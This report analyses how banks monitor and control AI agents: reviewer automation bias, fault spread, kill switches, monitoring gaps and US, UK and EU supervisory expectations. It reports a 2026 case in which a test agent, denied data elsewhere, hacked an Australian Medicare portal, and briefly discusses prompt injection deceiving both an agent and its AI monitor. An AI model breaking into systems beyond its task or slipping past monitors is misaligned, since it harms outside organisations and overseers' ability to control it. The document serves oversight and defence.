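People can sometimes approve an agent's rules instead of its individual actions. In the Board's case study, the bank's analysts approve each fraud-detection rule that the agent proposes. One rule can cover thousands of payments, so this takes far less time than reviewing each payment, but a bad rule can also stop thousands of legitimate payments.

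The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reads the draft as favouring high-level command of agents, because reviewing each decision does not scale. This fits the final text's emphasis on approval if banks require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

### Approval without review

A person who approves hundreds of actions a day may stop checking them. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that training can't remove the bias. That is one person's opinion, and the problem probably varies between teams, so a bank should measure it among its own reviewers.

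The approval rate is the easiest thing to check, but it means little unless the bank knows how often the agent is wrong. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer catches every error, the probability that she approves 400 recommendations in a row is

0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%.

Such a run almost certainly means she is missing errors. But if the agent is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the run has a 67% probability and is no cause for concern.

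Review times also help. Someone who approves a case after four seconds can't have read the customer's messages, although a long review may only mean that the reviewer left the case open while away.

The bank can test reviewers better by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong into their queue and setting the software to discard any approvals of them, so that no customer is harmed. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because reviewers who notice an obvious error, such as a £9 million grocery bill, may still miss a subtle one, such as a misread text message.

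The bank can also measure how much the agent's recommendation influences reviewers by having them decide a random share of cases before seeing it. Suppose the agent turns out to be wrong in 100 of these cases and in 100 where reviewers saw the recommendation first. If reviewers made the same mistake as the agent in 15 of the first group and 40 of the second, seeing the recommendation probably caused about 25 of the 40 mistakes.

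The Financial Stability Board suggests reducing automation bias with performance measures that reward good oversight decisions, and with systems that show a confidence level for each output. The first seems more promising, because a bank that judges reviewers by the number of cases they clear encourages them to approve quickly, even if its policy requires careful review.

### How far a fault can spread

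The number of actions an agent takes between going wrong and stopping is

action rate × (time to detect + time to respond).

If a faulty agent takes 50 actions a minute, and staff need 15 minutes to notice the fault and five more to stop the agent, it will take 50 × 20 = 1,000 actions in that time. Some of them may be harmless, but staff will have to check them all. Limiting the agent to ten actions a minute would reduce the number to 200, even if staff were no faster.

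A less obvious fault can do more damage, because a kill switch doesn't help until someone notices the problem. If 1% of an agent's 10,000 daily actions go wrong and nobody notices for 60 days, it will have taken 6,000 wrong actions without ever appearing out of control. Sultan Meghji, a technology consultant and former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, told American Banker that this kind of "quiet disaster" is worse than a single catastrophe.

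Two well-documented cases show that detection and response can both fail badly. The first involved conventional software at a stockbroker and the second an AI company's test agent, so neither involved a bank's AI agent.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

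The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, orders intended for the new software activated the old function on that server. The function could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading.

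The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost over $460 million.

Staff could have caught the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and described the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

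When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the morning's average pace, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

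Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse by allowing incoming orders to activate the old function there too.

According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure. Software that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could probably have limited the damage by detecting that 212 orders were producing millions of trades. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them.

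Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, it noted that Knight's initial assessment of its controls, begun before that loss, had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Knight did not consider what would happen if the router itself failed, either in that assessment or in its later reviews.

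### The Medicare portal, 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent hacked the Medicare portal and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information.

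The dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Event | Australian date | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
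| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the discovery on 11 August and the delay in notifying the government at 84 days. The extra day seems to come from combining the US date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, so it must have kept some record of the agent's actions, but apparently no alarm prompted anyone to check it in June. The break-in happened between about four and five in the morning, so by August there was probably nothing left to stop. But a card agent that went wrong and kept working at 50 actions a minute would take nearly 3.9 million actions in the same 54 days.

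The warning was also slow to reach the right people. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily sweep. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A bank whose agent damages another organisation's systems should phone a named contact there, and should keep a list of contacts for every outside system the agent can reach.

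### Can software watch the agent?

Software could have compared Knight's orders within seconds, and it can check an agent's tool calls as quickly. People cannot watch 50 actions a minute for long. The Financial Stability Board accepts that AI may sometimes have to do the monitoring, although the financial institution and its staff remain accountable. Some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, according to The Asian Banker's account of a report from IOSCO, their international body.

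The main objection is that the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose 200 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are wrong. A monitor that independently catches 90% of errors would miss 20. But if the agent and the monitor use the same language model, they might both misread the same customer messages. If the monitor missed 100 of the 200 errors for this reason and caught 90% of the rest, it would miss 110 in total.

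A prompt injection in a customer's reply could also deceive both systems, if the monitor reads the reply too.

To make the monitor less likely to share the agent's mistakes, the bank can build it with ordinary code where possible and otherwise use a model from a different family, as with graders of written summaries. The bank can also give the monitor evidence that the agent did not write, such as the card system's records.

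None of this guarantees that the two systems fail independently, because different models may have been trained on much of the same text. The bank should therefore test the pair with difficult cases and count how often the monitor misses the agent's actual errors. Planted errors are less useful here if they are all of a kind the agent never makes.

The bank also needs to know when the monitor has stopped working. It could send a harmless test fault through the system every few minutes and alert staff if no alarm follows. It should do this during busy periods as well as quiet ones, given what happened to Knight's monitoring tool.

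### Designing a kill switch

Surveys suggest that many banks lack defined kill switches, but installing one is probably easier than preparing to use it. Chabria argued in American Banker that the real challenge is having a rehearsed plan that sets out who has the authority to use the switch, what triggers it, what replaces the stopped system, and who notifies the regulator and customers.

Software should be able to measure the trigger, and the first restriction should take effect automatically. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but the router sent millions of orders while they looked for the cause.

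Authority to stop an agent matters most at night, when senior staff are harder to reach. If the duty manager has to spend ten minutes finding a director, an agent taking 50 actions a minute will take another 500. The bank should therefore let fairly junior staff stop the agent, and make clear that it won't punish them for a reasonable false alarm. Restarting the agent should require more senior approval, ideally with the independent risk function's agreement, because the team that runs the agent will be under pressure to restart it.

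The switch must also work without the agent's cooperation. Sending the agent an instruction to stop relies on the part of the system that may have failed. Using separate software to reject the agent's tool calls and disable its login is safer. The switch also has to stop any other agents carrying out the first one's requests. If a vendor runs the agent, the bank may be unable to shut it down, but can still cut off the agent's access to the bank's systems.

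Meghji recommends a series of graduated controls instead of a single red button. For the card agent, they might look like this, with thresholds that a real bank would have to test:

| Control | Restriction | Example trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | At most ten blocks a minute | Blocks reach three times the normal rate |
| Constrain | No refunds, and no blocks for payments under £500 | Staff reverse more than 5% of the past hour's blocks |
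| Require approval | An investigator approves every action | The cause of the reversals is still unknown after 30 minutes |
| Full stop | No actions, and no working login | The agent uses a permission it should not have |

The bank does not have to go through these in order. It should immediately stop an agent that has gained access to the payment system, but may just need to throttle one that has only become slow.

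Requiring approval is only realistic if the bank also slows the agent down. If the agent takes 50 actions a minute and each review takes two minutes, 100 people would have to review continuously to keep up. Five reviewers could handle 2.5 actions a minute, so the bank would have to limit the agent to about that rate, and less urgent cases would have to wait.

### When stopping causes harm

Meghji also warns that taking an AI system offline during payments or fraud screening, without a fallback, is an operational incident in itself. If the card agent stops, fraudulent payments may go through. If it stops halfway through a case, it may have blocked a customer's card without ordering a new one, and she could be abroad with no way to pay.

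The bank therefore has to compare the cost of stopping with the cost of waiting. Suppose a faulty agent would do £250 of damage a minute, and stopping it would let through £40 of fraud a minute whether or not there was a fault. If q is the probability that the alarm is real, stopping costs less on average when

250q > 40,

or when q is above 16%. Now suppose the bank has a simple fallback, such as a fixed rule that declines unusually large payments, and it prevents half of the extra fraud. The cost of stopping falls to £20 a minute and the threshold to 8%. A good fallback therefore lets staff act on weaker evidence, which saves time when the alarm is real.

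Stopping an agent can leave transactions half-finished, so the switch could reject new cases immediately while ordinary software completes or reverses the payments already under way. The agent shouldn't do this, since it may be the cause of the problem. Each payment also needs a unique reference number so that the system can reject the duplicate if the agent resends a payment after a restart.

Staff can find many of these problems by rehearsing a shutdown. Chabria goes as far as to say, "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." Testing on live payments is somewhat risky, but the bank can start in a simulation and then stop the live agent for a small share of cases during a quiet hour. It should record the time between the alarm and the agent's last action, and check that every unfinished case reached a person.

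Rehearsals should also include attacks that a kill switch alone would not end. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a UK industry group that plans for disruption, added one to its scenario library in 2026. In it, an attacker uses generative and agentic AI to get past an institution's internal controls, create staff accounts and use them for theft and fraud. Stopping the bank's own agents would leave those accounts open, so staff would also have to find and close them.

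## Why does monitoring of agents lag?

The most likely reason banks monitor agents less than other AI is that agents are new. Shortages of skills and tools probably contribute, as does the limited power of most agents, which can make light monitoring reasonable. The evidence is indirect because none of the surveys reports why some banks don't monitor agents.

In Deloitte's bank survey, monitoring coverage was almost the same for generative AI as for traditional AI, and clearly lower only for agents. A problem that affects generative AI and agents equally therefore can't explain why monitoring is weaker for agents, although it could explain why monitoring is weak in general.

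The table ranks nine explanations by the strength of the evidence that they cause the gap.

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were true | Evidence that it causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are new | Coverage rises the longer banks use a technology | Moderate |
| Skills, tools and standards are missing | Banks with trained staff and suitable tools monitor more of their agents | Some |
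| Most agents have little power | The unmonitored agents are the ones that can do least harm | Some |
| Responsibility is split | Coverage is lower where several teams share an agent | Weak |
| Providers disclose too little | Coverage is lower for bought agents than for those built in-house | Weak |
| Agents are harder to monitor | The gap remains after years of use | Only plausible |
| Banks don't know which agents they run | Coverage rises once a bank completes its AI inventory | Only plausible |
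| Competition rewards early deployment | The banks that deploy fastest monitor least | Only plausible |
| Guidance is unclear | Coverage is lower where supervisors have said less about agents | Only plausible |

### Will monitoring of agents catch up?

Generative AI can help show whether monitoring lags because a technology is new or because it is hard to check. It is newer than traditional AI and harder to check, but banks have used it for longer than they have used agents. Monitoring of generative AI should have largely caught up by now if newness is the main cause, but should still be behind if difficulty is.

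No published survey seems to allow the ideal comparison, between the share of banks that monitored generative AI in 2023 or 2024 and the share in 2026. Deloitte's survey has only one observation per bank. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) included questions on generative AI for the first time, so its data on the topic start in 2024. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that its respondents and the scope of its questions changed in the 2026 edition. New Relic probably changed its question too.

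Figures on AI autonomy may not be comparable, because some are shares of use cases and others are shares of firms. In 2024, 2% of AI use cases in UK finance were fully autonomous, according to The Stack. In 2026, 2% of firms had deployed agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The matching percentages therefore don't show that autonomy has stood still.

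Deloitte's 2026 comparison between kinds of AI favours newness as the explanation for the lag. A bank can't check a written summary against a later outcome as it can a fraud score, yet monitoring coverage is only two points lower for generative AI than for traditional AI. Banks have also had longer to organise oversight of generative AI than of agents. In 2025, CIO Dive quoted JoAnn Stonier of Mastercard as saying that AI governance committees "really only got going at the end of 2023 or start of 2024". Such committees had been working for more than two years by the time of Deloitte's survey, mostly before agents became common.

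This is moderate evidence at best. Nobody measured monitoring coverage of generative AI in its early days, so it may never have lagged. Difficulty may also affect how well banks monitor AI more than whether they do. FICO, which sells analytics software, and the research firm Corinium surveyed more than 250 bank technology executives in 2025. Only 7% said their organisation had fully integrated standards for monitoring models, though many more could truthfully say their bank monitors its AI in some way.

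Agents could also keep changing faster than banks can adapt. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, counted more than 20 new frontier models since late 2025 and described firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. By the time a bank finishes building checks for an agent's recommendations, the agent may already be acting on them.

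New Relic's next survey will help show whether monitoring of agents lags because they are harder to monitor. In the previous survey, respondents in finance expected monitoring coverage of both agents and AI applications to roughly double within a year. If only the figure for agents falls far short of that, difficulty would become a better explanation. If both figures fall far short, the respondents were probably too optimistic.

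### Skills, tools and standards

Few European banks have dedicated standards or tools for testing generative AI, let alone agents. In McKinsey's survey, 18% had validation standards for generative AI and 4% had dedicated validation tools. More banks (25%) had a dedicated validation team for generative and agentic AI, so some of these teams presumably have to write their own standards. Another 32% of banks were working on standards and 43% on tools. Even if all of them finish, about half of the banks will still lack standards and about half will lack tools.

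The sample was probably small. McKinsey's article gives eight different percentages for banks' work on generative and agentic AI, and all eight match fractions of 28 rounded to the nearest percent (4% is 1/28, 18% is 5/28 and 43% is 12/28). If 28 banks answered, the 4% with dedicated tools is one bank.

Training on AI governance is also uneven. In Deloitte's survey, a third of banks provided none or only ad hoc training, and 15% regularly trained all staff.

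These shortages clearly exist, but it is less clear that they cause the gap. Far more banks report monitoring generative AI than have special standards or tools for validating it, so a bank can evidently report monitoring without them. The shortages would reduce monitoring of agents more than monitoring of generative AI only if agents need more specialised tools. They probably do, since a bank has to simulate its own systems to test an agent properly and afterwards track the agent's actions across several of those systems.

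The lack of standards is the part of this explanation that applies most directly to agents. There is no common way to describe what an agent is allowed to do, and Hsu and colleagues add that commercial governance tools each use their own format. A bank with agents from three vendors might therefore have three sets of records that it cannot easily combine. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard themselves, so they have a reason to stress the need for one.

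In the Wolters Kluwer survey of US banks, 36.1% named model governance and validation as the top barrier to scaling AI safely, according to EMARKETER's *Banks’ AI adoption is moving faster than their guardrails*. However, the survey result is about AI in general, and a barrier to expanding AI may not explain why banks fail to monitor the systems they already run.

A survey could test this explanation by reporting monitoring coverage separately for banks with and without trained staff and suitable tools. Even a large difference would not prove the explanation, because a bank that has already decided to monitor its agents has a reason to buy the tools and train the staff.

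### Who is responsible for an agent?

Suppose the fraud team runs the card agent, a technology team maintains its software, the security team issues its logins and the model risk team tests its language model. Each team might watch only its own part and assume that another team is watching the whole. If refunds doubled overnight, the technology team would see software working normally and the security team would see a valid login.

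McKinsey's survey shows how banks divide the work of developing generative and agentic AI:

- 25% have a central team that develops use cases from start to finish.
- 43% have a hybrid arrangement, in which a central team sets priorities and gives support while several teams do the development.
- 32% let each area identify and develop its own use cases.

The question was about who develops AI, not who monitors it, so the result doesn't show that three quarters of banks have no clear owner for their agents. A bank could let every department build agents and still have one team monitor them all. McKinsey also cites another of its studies, in which 90% of banks had a central function or centre of excellence to manage AI. If only 28 banks answered the development question, the 95% interval for the 25% would run from about 13% to 43%, even with a random sample.

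McKinsey argues that ownership becomes harder to define as use cases multiply, particularly for approvals, monitoring and dealing with problems. This is the judgement of consultants who know the industry, but the article gives no figures on monitoring by type of ownership.

Deloitte has better evidence of unclear responsibility. In 36% of banks, executives' ownership of AI risk was unclear or not formally defined, and in another 28% it was defined on paper but lacked visible leadership. In the remaining 37%, leaders explicitly owned AI risk decisions or visibly exercised accountability for them (the shares total 101% because of rounding). Deloitte also found that banks with unclear ownership scored worse on governance overall, but this is partly true by definition, because the governance index includes ownership.

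Technology executives describe similar divisions. In the FICO and Corinium survey, nearly three quarters of the 125 chief analytics and AI officers said their business and IT teams did not collaborate enough. Barbara Widholm, an AI executive at the US bank State Street, said fragmentation between chief AI officers and chief technology officers limited the value of AI.

The timing is also consistent with split responsibility lowering monitoring coverage. Cognizant's *Scaling AI in banking* claims that most banks ran AI through one central team until the end of 2024 and began letting business units build their own systems in 2025, around when agents were spreading. Cognizant sells technology services to banks and gives no survey data for the claim. If both changes happened together, their timing can't show whether split responsibility or the newness of agents lowered coverage.

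The main problem with this explanation is that generative AI also has divided ownership, yet its reported monitoring coverage is much higher. Divided ownership could still matter more for agents, because a writing tool can sit within one department, while the card agent needs access to systems that several departments run. Nobody has published coverage by number of teams involved, so this remains a reasonable guess.

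### What providers disclose

Deloitte warns in its article on agentic AI that banks' limited view of third-party agents creates "blind spots in monitoring", and McKinsey calls third-party models opaque to banks.

The problem affects important systems. According to Lewis Silkin, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey but 53% of the high-materiality ones. Reliance on suppliers and poor understanding have occurred together for some time. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the UK firms using AI in 2024 only partly understood it, and the law firm Linklaters also links firms' understanding to their reliance on outside providers.

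Lewis Silkin, another law firm, lists the contract terms firms seek from providers, including audit and oversight rights, information about training data and the model's behaviour and limitations, and terms on model updates and incidents. Firms probably wouldn't need to negotiate for these if every provider offered them as standard, but the list doesn't show how often providers refuse.

Small banks may have little bargaining power with suppliers. In the UK survey, the three largest suppliers of access to language models accounted for 54% of supplier relationships of that kind. A bank that dislikes one supplier's terms has few alternatives of similar size.

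Poor disclosure probably weakens monitoring more often than it prevents it, because a bank can still log an outside agent's requests to the bank's systems. Monitoring is much harder if the vendor runs the whole agent and sends back only a result. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, quoted in Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), says that regulators hold firms responsible for harm even when a supplier built the AI, but that this is harder to apply to autonomous systems that suppliers also manage.

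Banks also rent most of their generative AI from such providers, so secrecy about the underlying model can't explain why coverage is lower for agents, though secrecy about tools and memory might. To test this, a survey would have to compare coverage of agents that banks built with coverage of agents they bought, preferably among agents with similar powers.

### Agents the bank does not know about

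Hsu and colleagues say that many institutions struggle to state consistently which agents are in use, what those agents may do and what contains them. This is plausible, especially where thousands of employees can build their own agents, but they don't say how many institutions have this problem. Deloitte's figure on incomplete inventories would help, but it conflicts with other numbers in the same report.

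Agents that banks don't know about are also more likely to inflate the reported figure than to explain why it is low. They would lower it only if respondents knew their inventories were incomplete and answered "no" for that reason.

If a bank compiles a proper inventory, its measured coverage could therefore fall at first. A bank that monitors all ten of its known agents and then discovers another 30 would go from 100% to 25%, even though its oversight has improved. Coverage should rise as the bank starts monitoring the newly found agents.

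### Competition and unclear guidance

Competition could lead a bank to launch an agent before its monitoring is ready, because the bank gets the benefits at once and may never suffer any harm. In the survey by FT Longitude, 63% of banking leaders said they would use a model that barely explained its decisions if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity (IT-Online). They may still be unwilling to give up monitoring, and a bank can monitor the results of a model it doesn't understand.

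*FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten brokers had connected AI agents to live client accounts before anyone had written a framework for the practice. These firms were brokers rather than banks, and they may have had their own monitoring even without an official framework.

Deloitte found that banks with better governance had fully implemented AI in more business areas. This suggests that competition is not the main cause of the lag, because if it were, the banks that deploy AI fastest should have the weakest governance. The figures for staff use are more mixed. On average, 71% of employees used AI every week at both the best-governed and the worst-governed banks, compared with 54% at banks in the second-lowest group, so heavy use occurs under both strong and weak governance. None of these figures separates agents from other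 AI.

Many banks also seem to be in no hurry to adopt agents. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* says compliance, costs and inertia are slowing adoption.

Banks often monitor systems to satisfy their supervisors, so unclear guidance might reduce their monitoring of agents. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Monitoring Gap* reports that New Relic's survey respondents ranked security, governance, risk and compliance as the top reason to invest in observability. A budget request for monitoring agents may be harder to justify if no supervisor has said what that monitoring should include. In July 2026, the law firm TLT was still telling UK firms that clearer benchmarks would come later that year.

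The US exclusion of agents from model risk guidance doesn't explain Deloitte's figures well. The guidance also excludes generative AI, yet monitoring coverage of generative AI is high. The exclusion took effect in April 2026, only a month before Deloitte's panel survey, and fewer than a fifth of Deloitte's respondents worked for US banks. Other countries' guidance may have been unclear for longer, but Deloitte doesn't publish coverage by country. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of banks named regulatory complexity and compliance as a top challenge, which could equally mean that they face too many rules or too few.

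The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. Comparing the change in UK firms' coverage of agents after that date with the change elsewhere would give some idea of whether clearer guidance helps.

### Could lighter monitoring be reasonable?

A bank may be sensible to watch a small pilot less closely than its main fraud model. If an agent can only search public web pages and suggest a draft to one employee, daily checks by a risk team would waste money.

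Many agents seem to have limited freedom. Of the 105 firms that completed the full UK survey in 2026, 80% had deployed agents, but most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Even counting future plans, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. About two firms (2%) had broadly autonomous agents.

Many banks are also still experimenting with agents. In an American Banker survey commissioned by the AI company SoundHound, 18% of banking leaders said their bank was deploying agents and 33% said it was running pilots, so about two thirds of the banks with agents had only pilots. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA has found that some firms use small deployments of advanced AI to test whether they are ready for larger ones, though the FCA's work concerned cyber defence.

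Hong Kong's securities regulator says controls should match an application's permissions and potential impact, and it does not require a person to approve every output or action, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*.

An agent with little autonomy can still have wide access. In the Hong Kong regulator's survey of 20 large institutions, 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them, while 90% had connected AI tools of some kind to their internal systems. American Banker also reports that many banks are deploying autonomous agents in loan processing, underwriting and customer service, so not all agents in banks are minor.

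Proportionality is also a better reason for light monitoring than for no monitoring. A bank that reviews its pilot's action log once a month is monitoring the pilot, and could have told Deloitte so. Proportionality is most plausible as an explanation if respondents took "risk monitoring across the lifecycle" to mean something more formal than a monthly review, which can't be ruled out because Deloitte hasn't published the question.

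The absence of agents can't explain all of the weakness either. Deccan Herald's *AI agents in banking* describes an Accenture survey of banks in the Asia-Pacific region, in which 23% governed agents through a formal lifecycle and access model. Another 75% had no formal governance, left it to business units or tracked agents centrally with limited control. About 23% of the banks used no agents. Even if all of those banks were among the 75%, the remaining 52% had agents but no formal lifecycle and access model, which is 68% of the banks with agents (52 ÷ 77). Some of them may still monitor their agents informally, and nearly half of all the banks were running only pilots or using agents in a few functions.

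There is also some direct evidence of neglect. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the FCA, after testing with firms in 2026, concluded that many were still under-investing in governance. Some had added governance only after deployment or had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. These findings are stronger evidence than survey answers because the regulator observed the firms itself. However, they cover AI in general, and the article does not give the number of firms at fault.

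### Telling proportionate monitoring from neglect

Coverage figures would be much more useful if banks reported them by permission level. If two banks each monitor 44 of their 100 agents, the totals don't show whether the monitored agents have the same permissions.

| What the agent can do | Number of agents at each bank | Monitored at Bank A | Monitored at Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data only | 60 | 4 | 40 |
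| Make reversible changes, such as blocking a card | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Make irreversible changes, such as sending money | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 44 |

Bank A appears to have focused its monitoring where mistakes do the most harm. Bank B may have started with the agents that are easiest to monitor, and it does not monitor the ten that can send money. The two banks would look identical in a survey that measured only total coverage.

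The table would still need to break agents down by the data they can reach. If one of Bank A's 56 unmonitored agents can read the whole customer database, the bank has missed a serious risk. The autonomy tiers that Hsu and colleagues propose would not reveal this risk by themselves, because an agent that can only read and suggest belongs in the lowest tier no matter how much data it can read.

Recording dates would also help measure the lag. If a bank lets its card agent issue refunds from 1 March but only starts tracking the total refunded on 1 June, the agent has had that power without suitable monitoring for 92 days. The bank could add up these days across all its agents for each permission level. A high total for agents that move money would be hard to defend as proportionate.

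The bank's records should also show whether anyone chose the lighter monitoring. A note written before launch might say that the agent can read only public documents, that a monthly check is enough and that the bank will reconsider if the agent gains a new tool. If the bank justified the lighter monitoring only after an auditor asked, it is more likely that nobody had thought about it before.

Supervisors could collect these figures from many banks in the same format, but most don't yet collect far simpler data on the industry's adoption of AI. Global News reports that only 24% of the financial authorities surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collect such data, and that 43% have no plans to start within two years.

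## What do supervisors expect?

Supervisors expect banks to monitor all three kinds of AI, but very little of what they have written specifically about agents is binding.

Supervisors' expectations take the form of law, guidance and voluntary practices. If the card agent wrongly closes the alert on the £900 payment and the customer loses the money, UK payment law generally requires the bank to refund her, whatever kind of software made the mistake. Supervisory guidance might lead an examiner to ask why nobody noticed that the agent was closing such alerts. Voluntary practices list controls the bank could have considered, but nobody can penalise it for ignoring the list.

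Guidance carries more weight in some countries than in others. US regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from their guidance on models. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) doesn't treat a breach of its guidelines as an offence, but it may consider the breach when it assesses a firm's risk.

### Why US model guidance leaves out agents

The Federal Reserve and other US regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, their April 2026 guidance on models, in a footnote. The only reason they gave is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic tools are not exempt from supervision, because general expectations for banks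 still apply to them.

In the card case, the guidance covers the fraud score because a traditional model produces it. The exclusion applies to the drafted summary and the agent that blocks the card, even though the agent may rely on the score.

Whether the guidance covers a system also depends more on its technology than on its risk. If a bank replaced its fraud model with a language model that produced the same kind of score, the guidance would no longer cover it. The bank would have little reason to do this just to avoid the guidance, which isn't enforceable, but its written policy might no longer require anyone to compare the scores with outcomes.

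Several other duties don't depend on the type of AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender must be able to give specific reasons for refusing someone a loan. Guidance from 2023 holds a bank responsible for work that vendors do on its behalf. Regulators can also act against unsafe or unsound practices, whatever technology is involved.

More specific guidance may follow. The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA. A request for information creates no new duties, and any rules or guidance based on the answers would come later.

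### Does the exclusion leave a gap?

Two opinion pieces in American Banker disagree about what the exclusion means. One, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that bankers now have to work out for themselves how to handle many concerns about AI, especially agents. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. The growth figure is weak evidence about banks because the lawsuits are not specific to banking, and few companies used generative AI in 2021, so the rise could have started from a handful of cases.

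American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left generative AI and agents out of the new guidance because any fixed framework would soon be out of date, and that banks still have to govern them. It also contrasts the old guidance, which was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, with the new guidance, in which regulators recognise the risk of not using models at all.

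The old guidance would probably have suited agents badly. A bank could have given its card agent the required annual review and still had no record of which customers' files the agent opened. The guidance also may not have covered agents at all, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. The April exclusion may therefore have removed less than it seems to.

But the exclusion makes it harder for an examiner to object early. Suppose she finds that a bank keeps no log of its card agent's tool calls. She can't cite a passage in the model guidance, so she has to argue that the missing log breaks another rule or is itself unsafe or unsound. That argument is much easier to make after the agent has lost money.

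Regulators could have reduced this problem by issuing a short statement of minimum controls, which examiners could have cited while the agencies worked on a complete framework. Any agent that can change customers' accounts needs an action log, its own login and a tested way to stop it, and these needs are unlikely to change with the next generation of models.

### What US examiners are asking

US examiners are reportedly asking about agents anyway. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 13 October, describes written and verbal inquiries to large, mid-size and smaller banks. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC want to know:

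- what limits a bank places on its agents, and what prevents them from exceeding their authority
- how the bank monitors and approves their actions
- whether it can track and audit their decisions
- whether people remain involved in key decisions
- how it can shut an agent down

This account comes from Reuters, which spoke to six unnamed people about regulators in several countries and attributed the questions about limits, monitoring and audit to two of them. The three US agencies declined to comment. It is unclear how many banks received the questions or whether they all received the same ones. The inquiries also focus on cybersecurity, including whether banks use agents to defend their systems, so examiners may have asked less about agents that handle refunds or loans.

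The account is still plausible because these are obvious questions to ask about software that acts by itself. The sources also claimed only that regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

Even without a rule, examiners' questions can change what banks do. A bank that can't explain how it would stop an agent will probably want an answer before the examiner returns. But nobody has defined a good answer, so one bank might show the results of a rehearsal in which staff stopped the agent within two minutes, while another might show a paragraph in its AI policy.

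European supervisors have focused more on recovery from attacks. In July the European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats, including better backups. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said euro-zone banks also had to map their own and their suppliers' use of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps.

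### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

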